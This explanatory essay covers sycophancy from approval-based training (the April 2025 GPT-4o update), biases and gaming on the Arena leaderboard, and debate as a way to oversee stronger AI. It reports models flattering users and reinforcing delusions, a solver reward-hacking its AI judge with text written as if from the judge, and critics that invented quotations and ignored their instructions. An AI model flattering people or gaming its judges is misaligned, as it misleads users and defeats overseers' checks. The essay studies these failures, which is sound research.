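GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI updated it in April 2025. OpenAI trained it with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

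Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In trials like this, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, which of two replies users choose, and how much they use the product. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

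OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial had gone well.

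OpenAI says that besides flattering people, the new version of ChatGPT validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

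In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test updates before release. In a longer account, it added that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and take its testers' impressions more seriously.

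### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it suggested that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

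To test this, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two. It reports no such comparison in either of its accounts, so the claim about the role of the thumbs data is an informed inference by people who could see the training records.

OpenAI restored a version of ChatGPT from late March, which seems to be among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A reward signal introduced in April can't have caused sycophancy in March. But OpenAI said in its first account that it normally uses thumbs feedback to train its models, so earlier versions may have learned from it in some other way.

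OpenAI also optimized for approval when it chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. OpenAI then chose the version whose replies people preferred and which brought them back most often. This is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates and users as the judge. If users like flattery, this selection would favor the most flattering finalist even if no candidate had been trained on thumbs ratings from users. In laboratory studies, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, which is some evidence that users do like flattery.

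Choosing among a handful of candidates applies very little optimization pressure, yet the flattery still got past a large company's checks. Many users noticed it immediately and complained. The trial measured average reactions, while the complaints came from the most vocal users, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of people the flattery pleased or misled.

The harm is even harder to estimate. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Many of these conversations took place over the spring and summer, not just in the few days the April update was live. There is also no comparison group to show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

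### How votes become a ranking

OpenAI keeps most of its feedback data private. Much more is public about Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types in any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. These votes are used to rank the models on a leaderboard. Developers advertise their positions on it, so they have a strong reason to optimize for visitors' votes.

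Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in games. Each chatbot i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats chatbot j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A computer finds the chatbot strengths that best explain all the recorded votes, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. This method can compare two chatbots that were never paired, using opponents they have in common. The score measures how often people prefer a chatbot's answers, whatever their reasons.

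### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

In August 2024 the group that started the site tried to separate the reasons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of style to the calculation: an answer's length, and its numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. For each vote, the calculation then estimates

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style),

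where γ is the effect of a style feature. The strengths that come out are estimates of how the chatbots would compare if their answers looked alike.

Length mattered by far the most, with a γ of 0.249. If the features are scaled in the usual way, an advantage of one standard deviation in relative length was worth about 43 points of Arena score. The same advantage in lists was worth about 5 points, and in headings or bold text about 3 or 4. The correction moved some chatbots a long way:

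| Chatbot | Rank from votes alone | Rank after correcting for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Small, cheap models that had been tied with much larger ones fell the most. But the top model stayed the same, so style can't account for the whole ranking.

A later analysis by Arena also examined emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. These are raw win rates, so positive answers may win partly because better models also give more cheerful answers.

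Not all of this should count as error. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better. Correcting for length would then penalize chatbots for being helpful. Lists and headings can also make a text easier to use. The data come from ordinary votes rather than an experiment that varied style while keeping content the same, so they can't establish how much of the effect is a persuasion exploit.

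Some influences on votes are clearly unrelated to quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026, after the site began turning some one-on-one chats into comparisons, voters in those comparisons favored the answer on the left. Arena now corrects for this too.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, but the score was for "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta released. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the announcement on his blog.

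After complaints, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

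The operators then tested the downloadable version. According to AiNews, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena corrected for style, tone and emojis.

This is the clearest public case of a company tuning a chatbot to win votes from a large crowd. The tuning evidently won votes, at least some of them for the chatbot's style. But nobody has published a comparison of how accurate the two versions' answers were, or said exactly how Meta trained the experimental one. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the chatbot hid weak answers behind emojis or gave equally good answers in a livelier tone.

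### Choosing the best of many entries

Meta had 27 private models on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about two million contests on the site. A developer could test several versions anonymously and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had both an interest in the outcome and inside knowledge of how the site works.

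A developer can gain by testing several versions of a model and keeping the best score, even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on who happened to vote. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

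Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the highest score is selecting for noise. The margins were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest score among 27 identical models would then be about 20 points above their true level.

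The operators estimate a smaller advantage, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and point out that it disappears as people cast new votes after the release. Singh and colleagues give larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures aren't much use because they differ so much, and Arena objects that the gain depends on a spread between versions that the team chose arbitrarily.

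Arena's argument about new votes addresses luck, but not a bias that voters share. If one of 27 versions wins because people like its emojis, it will keep winning with new voters who like emojis too. Arena maintains that any substantial gain must come from real improvement in the model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Its position holds only if the model that wins the most votes is the best one, which is disputed.

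Access to the votes and prompts also helps developers. In the same study, the team trained three copies of a small model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on a general knowledge exam didn't improve, going from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the leaderboard. The operators object that an AI judge decided these contests, not people. The exam also wouldn't reveal a real improvement in conversation.

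The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few large companies. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that Cohere itself had nine models tested before release in early 2025.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that announces a score before its model is public must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Scores based on earlier private tests are marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. These rules address the mismatch between the tested and released versions of Llama 4, and most of the advantage from lucky scores. Developers can still test several versions in private and withdraw the ones they don't want,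 which Singh and colleagues had asked the site to forbid.

Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. Its leaderboard for AI agents, introduced in June 2026, is based on what happens during a task, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. In October it added an index of unreliable conduct, which includes claiming that unfinished work is done.

### Hired raters and ordinary users

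Unlike hired annotators, users who rate replies with a thumbs up or down or vote on Arena know what they wanted and whether a reply helped. But they aren't paid to check the reply, and they often ask because they don't know the answer. When they ask about their own conduct or ideas, they also have a stake in hearing that they were right.

Annotators have no such stake and can take much longer. Surge AI, a company that sells this kind of work, had 490 paid evaluators spend 750 hours on 850 conversations with chatbots, about 53 minutes per conversation. A developer can also give annotators written standards and check their work. But annotators usually know nothing about the person who asked, so they are less able to tell whether an answer suits that person.

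Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the most direct comparison because their data included both kinds of judge. Arena's voters had a much stronger preference than the Community Alignment annotators for replies that endorsed invalid claims about morals or relationships. We would expect this from the difference in personal stakes, but the two collections also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them.

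Surge AI reports that its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer had made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company profits if developers distrust votes from unpaid users, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it chose the 500. People often disagree when two answers are about equally good, but the labelers in OpenAI's summarization experiment disagreed with each other only about a third of the time.

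Paying people isn't enough to make them check facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers and experts answers with deliberate flaws, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short or having bad grammar did. Hurried readers in a study by Wen and colleagues also accepted many wrong answers, even though they earned more for correct judgments. Time and the means to check seem to matter at least as much as pay.

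Usage figures measure quality less directly than votes or ratings do. A person may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or pleasant, or because they have come to depend on it, and a count of daily users doesn't separate these reasons. OpenAI tracked how often people returned, and the version it released in April 2025 did well on that measure.

### Measurements of current chatbots

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's replies in conversations like those on ChatGPT for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users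 and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large reductions, and the trials with real users at least used GPT-4o for comparison. But OpenAI both developed and graded the model. A model trained against a sycophancy score can also learn forms of flattery that the scoring misses, and a test with similar scoring would miss them too.

After OpenAI reduced its chatbot's sycophancy, it was under commercial pressure to make the chatbot more appealing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI later let people choose a "friendly" personality. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

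*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a more detailed measurement of sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which 37,657 asked for personal guidance. An AI classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, matched its praise to the merits of an idea and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

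The two high figures are for subjects where replies are hard to check. Claude has only one side's account of a quarrel between partners, and spiritual claims have no agreed test. The classifier faces the same difficulty, so its error rate may also be highest on these subjects. Supporting a person who describes being badly treated is sometimes right.

Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on this subject, and less often on other subjects as well. To measure this, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, had each model write the next reply, and graded the replies. The test is deliberately hard, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. The comparison would also be somewhat unfair to Opus 4.6 if some of the conversations came from that model,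 because Anthropic would have picked them for its failures.

Outside researchers have found less change across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared many models by release date on how much they flattered users and agreed with them, and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy. That counts against the fear that competition for approval is making every new chatbot more flattering than the last. Results also depend on the definition of sycophancy. The benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used include one that counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects and one that measures how much it protects the user's self-image, and a developer could improve a model on one without affecting the other.

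Tests from outside may also miss what users encounter. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which an AI model plays a user through 20 rounds of conversation on subjects such as conspiracy theories, and GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies for flattery, pushback and reinforcing delusions. SpiralBench reaches the chatbots through their APIs, but the consumer apps add their own system prompts and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI reported after the April episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

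## Experiments that give the judge an opposing argument

Most of the texts described so far reached the judge unopposed. When a model invented statistics about open-access publishing, the training gave nothing a reason to point this out. Debate adds an opponent that earns its reward by doing so. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed roughly this procedure:

1. Two AI models argue for different answers to the same question.
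2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training over many debates makes both better at winning.

Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Someone defending a false claim has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to point out one mistake that the judge can check.

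Board games show why debate might let a judge settle questions too big to examine in full. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win within forty moves. A complete proof would have to cover every reply Black could make, which is far too much to read. But if two perfect players play the game out, the judge only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues make this point using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

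"AI safety via debate" also reports a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

In imitative generalization, debate might let a judge evaluate a hypothesis z that is too large to read. In Christiano's version, two models debate what to predict about a question if everything in z is true, and the judge reads only the passages they quote. The models could also debate how plausible z is, although Irving and Shah couldn't agree on how such a debate would end.

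An opponent could help with a short hypothesis too. The false story about sled teams beat the true description of huskies by only 1 point of log probability. An opponent could point out that there is no record of sled teams labeling the photos. If that objection lowered the story's log prior by more than 1 point, the true description would win again. But an opponent could also attack the true description, because "wolf-like" is vague, so debate helps only if the objections to the false text are more convincing than the objections to the true one.

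### Hidden passages and verified quotes

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the main early experiment with AI debaters. They used reading questions from QuALITY, as Wen's team later did, but hid the story from the judge. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo had the full text, typically about 7,000 tokens. One argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, over three rounds of up to 150 words each. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked for the judge whether each was genuine.

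For comparison, other judges questioned a single advisor, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The advisor could write 300 words per round, so judges in both conditions had about the same amount to read.

| Judge | No help | Lone advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 88% is close to the accuracy of people who can read the story, which is about 89% on questions of this kind and probably higher on the especially clear ones that Khan and colleagues selected. The judges were 21 people who had done well in training. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. They were more accurate when they were more confident, reaching 94% on the roughly two-thirds of questions where they were at least 75% sure of their verdict.

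Two features protected these judges. The opposing debater also had the story and could quote whatever a misleading debater left out, and the program exposed invented quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the program, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the real story couldn't tell. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

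The result was better than earlier work had suggested. According to Khan and colleagues, most previous studies used human debaters. In two of those studies, short debates on the same kind of question did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

### Why persuasion helped in one design and hurt in the other

Khan and colleagues then used best-of-n selection to make the models more persuasive. They generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of GPT-4 Turbo rated most convincing without having seen the story. This comes close to the experiment missing from the dispute over Wen's study, because the arguing model had the story and the judge didn't.

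With a lone advisor, more selection made AI judges less accurate. With two debaters, it made them more accurate. Some arithmetic shows how both can happen. A judge who hears a lone advisor has an accuracy of

½ × (R + 1 − W),

where R is the chance of believing an advisor who defends the right answer, and W is the chance of believing one who defends the wrong answer. Suppose selection raises R from 80% to 90% and W from 30% to 60%. The advisor has become more persuasive either way, but the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. An advisor that always persuaded the judge would leave accuracy at 50%, because its success would carry no information about which answer was right.

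Something like this happened in the experiment, where selection increased W more than R. This may be because the models had already learned to argue well for true answers during ordinary training, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

In a debate, the judge compares two arguments, and selection improves both. Khan and colleagues rated the debaters on the scale that Chatbot Arena uses for chatbots. If a debater's rating is a points higher when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one, the judge chooses correctly with probability

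1 / (1 + 10^(−a/400)).

Adding 300 points to both sides' ratings leaves a unchanged, so a persuasive trick that works equally well for either answer cancels out. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the ratings, and an advantage of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76%. In the experiment, a grew as the debaters became more persuasive. The story contained more genuine support for the right answer, so debaters who were better at choosing quotations gained more from defending that answer.

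But a could also shrink. If the best trick were one that only a debater with the wrong answer needed, such as inventing evidence, more optimization might favor that debater. The program that checked quotations ruled out the most obvious trick of this kind.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the lone advisor because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. A model free to choose would usually defend the answer it considered right.

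A lone AI persuader seems to gain little from arguing for the truth when the listener is unsure of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener had low confidence, and less persuasive for false claims only when the listener was already confident of the truth. The advantage of arguing for the truth was also smaller for AI models than for human persuaders. So on hard questions, any advantage for the truth probably has to come from an opponent or from evidence the judge can check.

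### When the judge can already see everything

The opponent in Khan's experiment supplied facts that the judge didn't have, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from exposing bad arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on more kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and got more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. The opponent's ability to reveal hidden evidence therefore seems to have been the judge's main protection. Without such evidence, the opponent has to point out something the judge overlooked, and the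 judge has to recognize that the point is right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when that happens. In their version, one model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was correct. The table compares this with the same setup without the critic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the answer for itself.

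| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the two sides' arguments instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the stronger critic and the checking judge appeared in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

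Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange. On the programming problems, a second advisor defending its own answer didn't have the same effect, so an independent check helped the judge more than extra argument did.

This fits earlier findings by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) that critiques written by AI models help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent flaws. An invented flaw could make a judge reject a good answer, but in the pairs that benefited from a critic, the share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. The critic lowered the judge's false positive rate in these pairs by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, though these critics had not been trained to win.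 When they were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad answer.

### Training models to debate

Rewarding a critic for persuading the judge gives it an incentive to invent flaws, and it does invent them in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model as both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and a critic, which argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each solution had the right final answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the share against. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

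Without a critic, the solver learned the tricks described earlier. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by someone else, such as the judge. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%.

With a critic, the solver stopped using these tricks, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding the same model for correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The 2.1-point gain is small, but the stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

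Apart from the critic, the judge's main protection in this experiment was a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

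The reward also led the critic to ignore its instructions. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws. By the end of training, it rarely conceded anything and behaved like a critic told to argue against every solution. A solver told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore its instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

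The critic became more dishonest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge easily believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, though the solver's replies became just as aggressive. The judge could see the solution, so a program like Khan's could have caught the fake quotations automatically.

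In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, but that wasn't enough to convince the judge. When the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

Other training experiments differ on how serious the exploitation is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported better judgments after debate training on QuALITY questions. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier maths problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

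### People judging debates between current models

The DeepMind study used only an AI judge. The latest evidence about human judges comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the debaters to argue but didn't train them to win.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and tested them on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read material about the subject and chose again. When the material was a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the subject, such as thinking that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

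Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone advisor, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike a lone advisor, corrects people's judgments.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and finished only 7.6 points above it. With about 90 people in the group, that margin could be luck, and so could the 8.9-point gap between the two groups' final accuracies. The result is much weaker than Khan's 88%, probably because these debaters had no hidden story to quote and the judges had no program to verify what they read. Confident judges were more reliable here as well. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were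 that confident.

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an opposing argument protects people from rhetoric. Their 369 participants read debates about detective stories in which one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the full story and had to keep to its facts. The researchers then left one side's arguments unchanged and rewrote the other's to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit people's tendency to stick with what they read first.

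These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique. The overall effect may be larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI models. However, nobody optimized the arguments against human judges. The opponent also never got to respond to the rewritten version, and might have objected to the jargon or used the same techniques, which could have cancelled the effect.

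Noticing the rhetoric may have helped people resist it. Those who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants who could have identified that side did so.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so the real culprit may simply have been easier to identify in the stories where the side accusing them spoke first.

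### A flaw that neither side can find

All of these debates were short enough for the judge to read. Debaters would have to break something much larger, such as a library-sized z, into parts and argue about only a few of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to reach a conclusion quickly even when an argument that people could check step by step would be far too long to write out. In the original scheme, one debater divides its argument into smaller claims and the opponent picks the one it thinks is false. The first debater then divides that claim, and they repeat the process until a person can check what is left.

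In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they found when testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

Prime numbers provide a small example. A debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 89, so the debater divides the possibilities into three claims:

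- 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 30.
- It has no factor from 31 to 60.
- It has no factor from 61 to 89.

The last claim is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. The opponent can find the factor of a number this small and challenge the right claim, but neither debater may be able to do so for a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that the argument contains an error without knowing where it is.

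Suppose the dishonest debater divides the range into ten parts, then divides whichever part the opponent challenges into ten more, for six rounds in total. An opponent who can only guess reaches the false claim once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this form. If the number really were prime, an honest debater would divide the range in the same way, and the opponent would also fail to find a false claim. From the judge's point of view, the two debates look the same. (In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but many questions have no such test.)

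For a large z, an obfuscated argument might consist of thousands of plausible passages that together imply something false. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but have no single passage to show the judge. Such an argument can work without eloquence, and checking quotations doesn't help because every quotation is genuine.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in the argument. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true.

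1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides its argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The prover divides that claim in the same way, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

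The prover earns points in each round if the estimator's probabilities move in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The prover also scores better from the start if the estimator agrees with its answer.

With the large number, the estimator can use the fact that it isn't prime. It can treat each of the ten ranges as equally likely to be the one that contains the smallest factor. Each range then has a 90% chance of having no factor, but the whole argument has almost no chance of being right. The prover now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. It can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains very little, and its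 claim that the number is prime gets almost no credit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover, with somewhat more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only under two assumptions:

- The prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim that might come up.
- The argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

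They illustrate stability with medical studies. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. If each study has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim is wrong is at most 4%, however the errors are correlated. This argument is stable, unlike one with 100 steps that must all be correct. If each of those steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong, and the conclusion would never follow.

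The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing when the assumptions fail, but some correct answers will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer and using debate for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

Imitative generalization may require the less favorable kind of argument, because the human prior for a long z depends on every statement in z being true. The predicted answer to a single question might be more stable if many separate passages of z support it.

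The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method for building one requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The computation the proof allows for grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so that number has to stay small. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now among the paper's authors.

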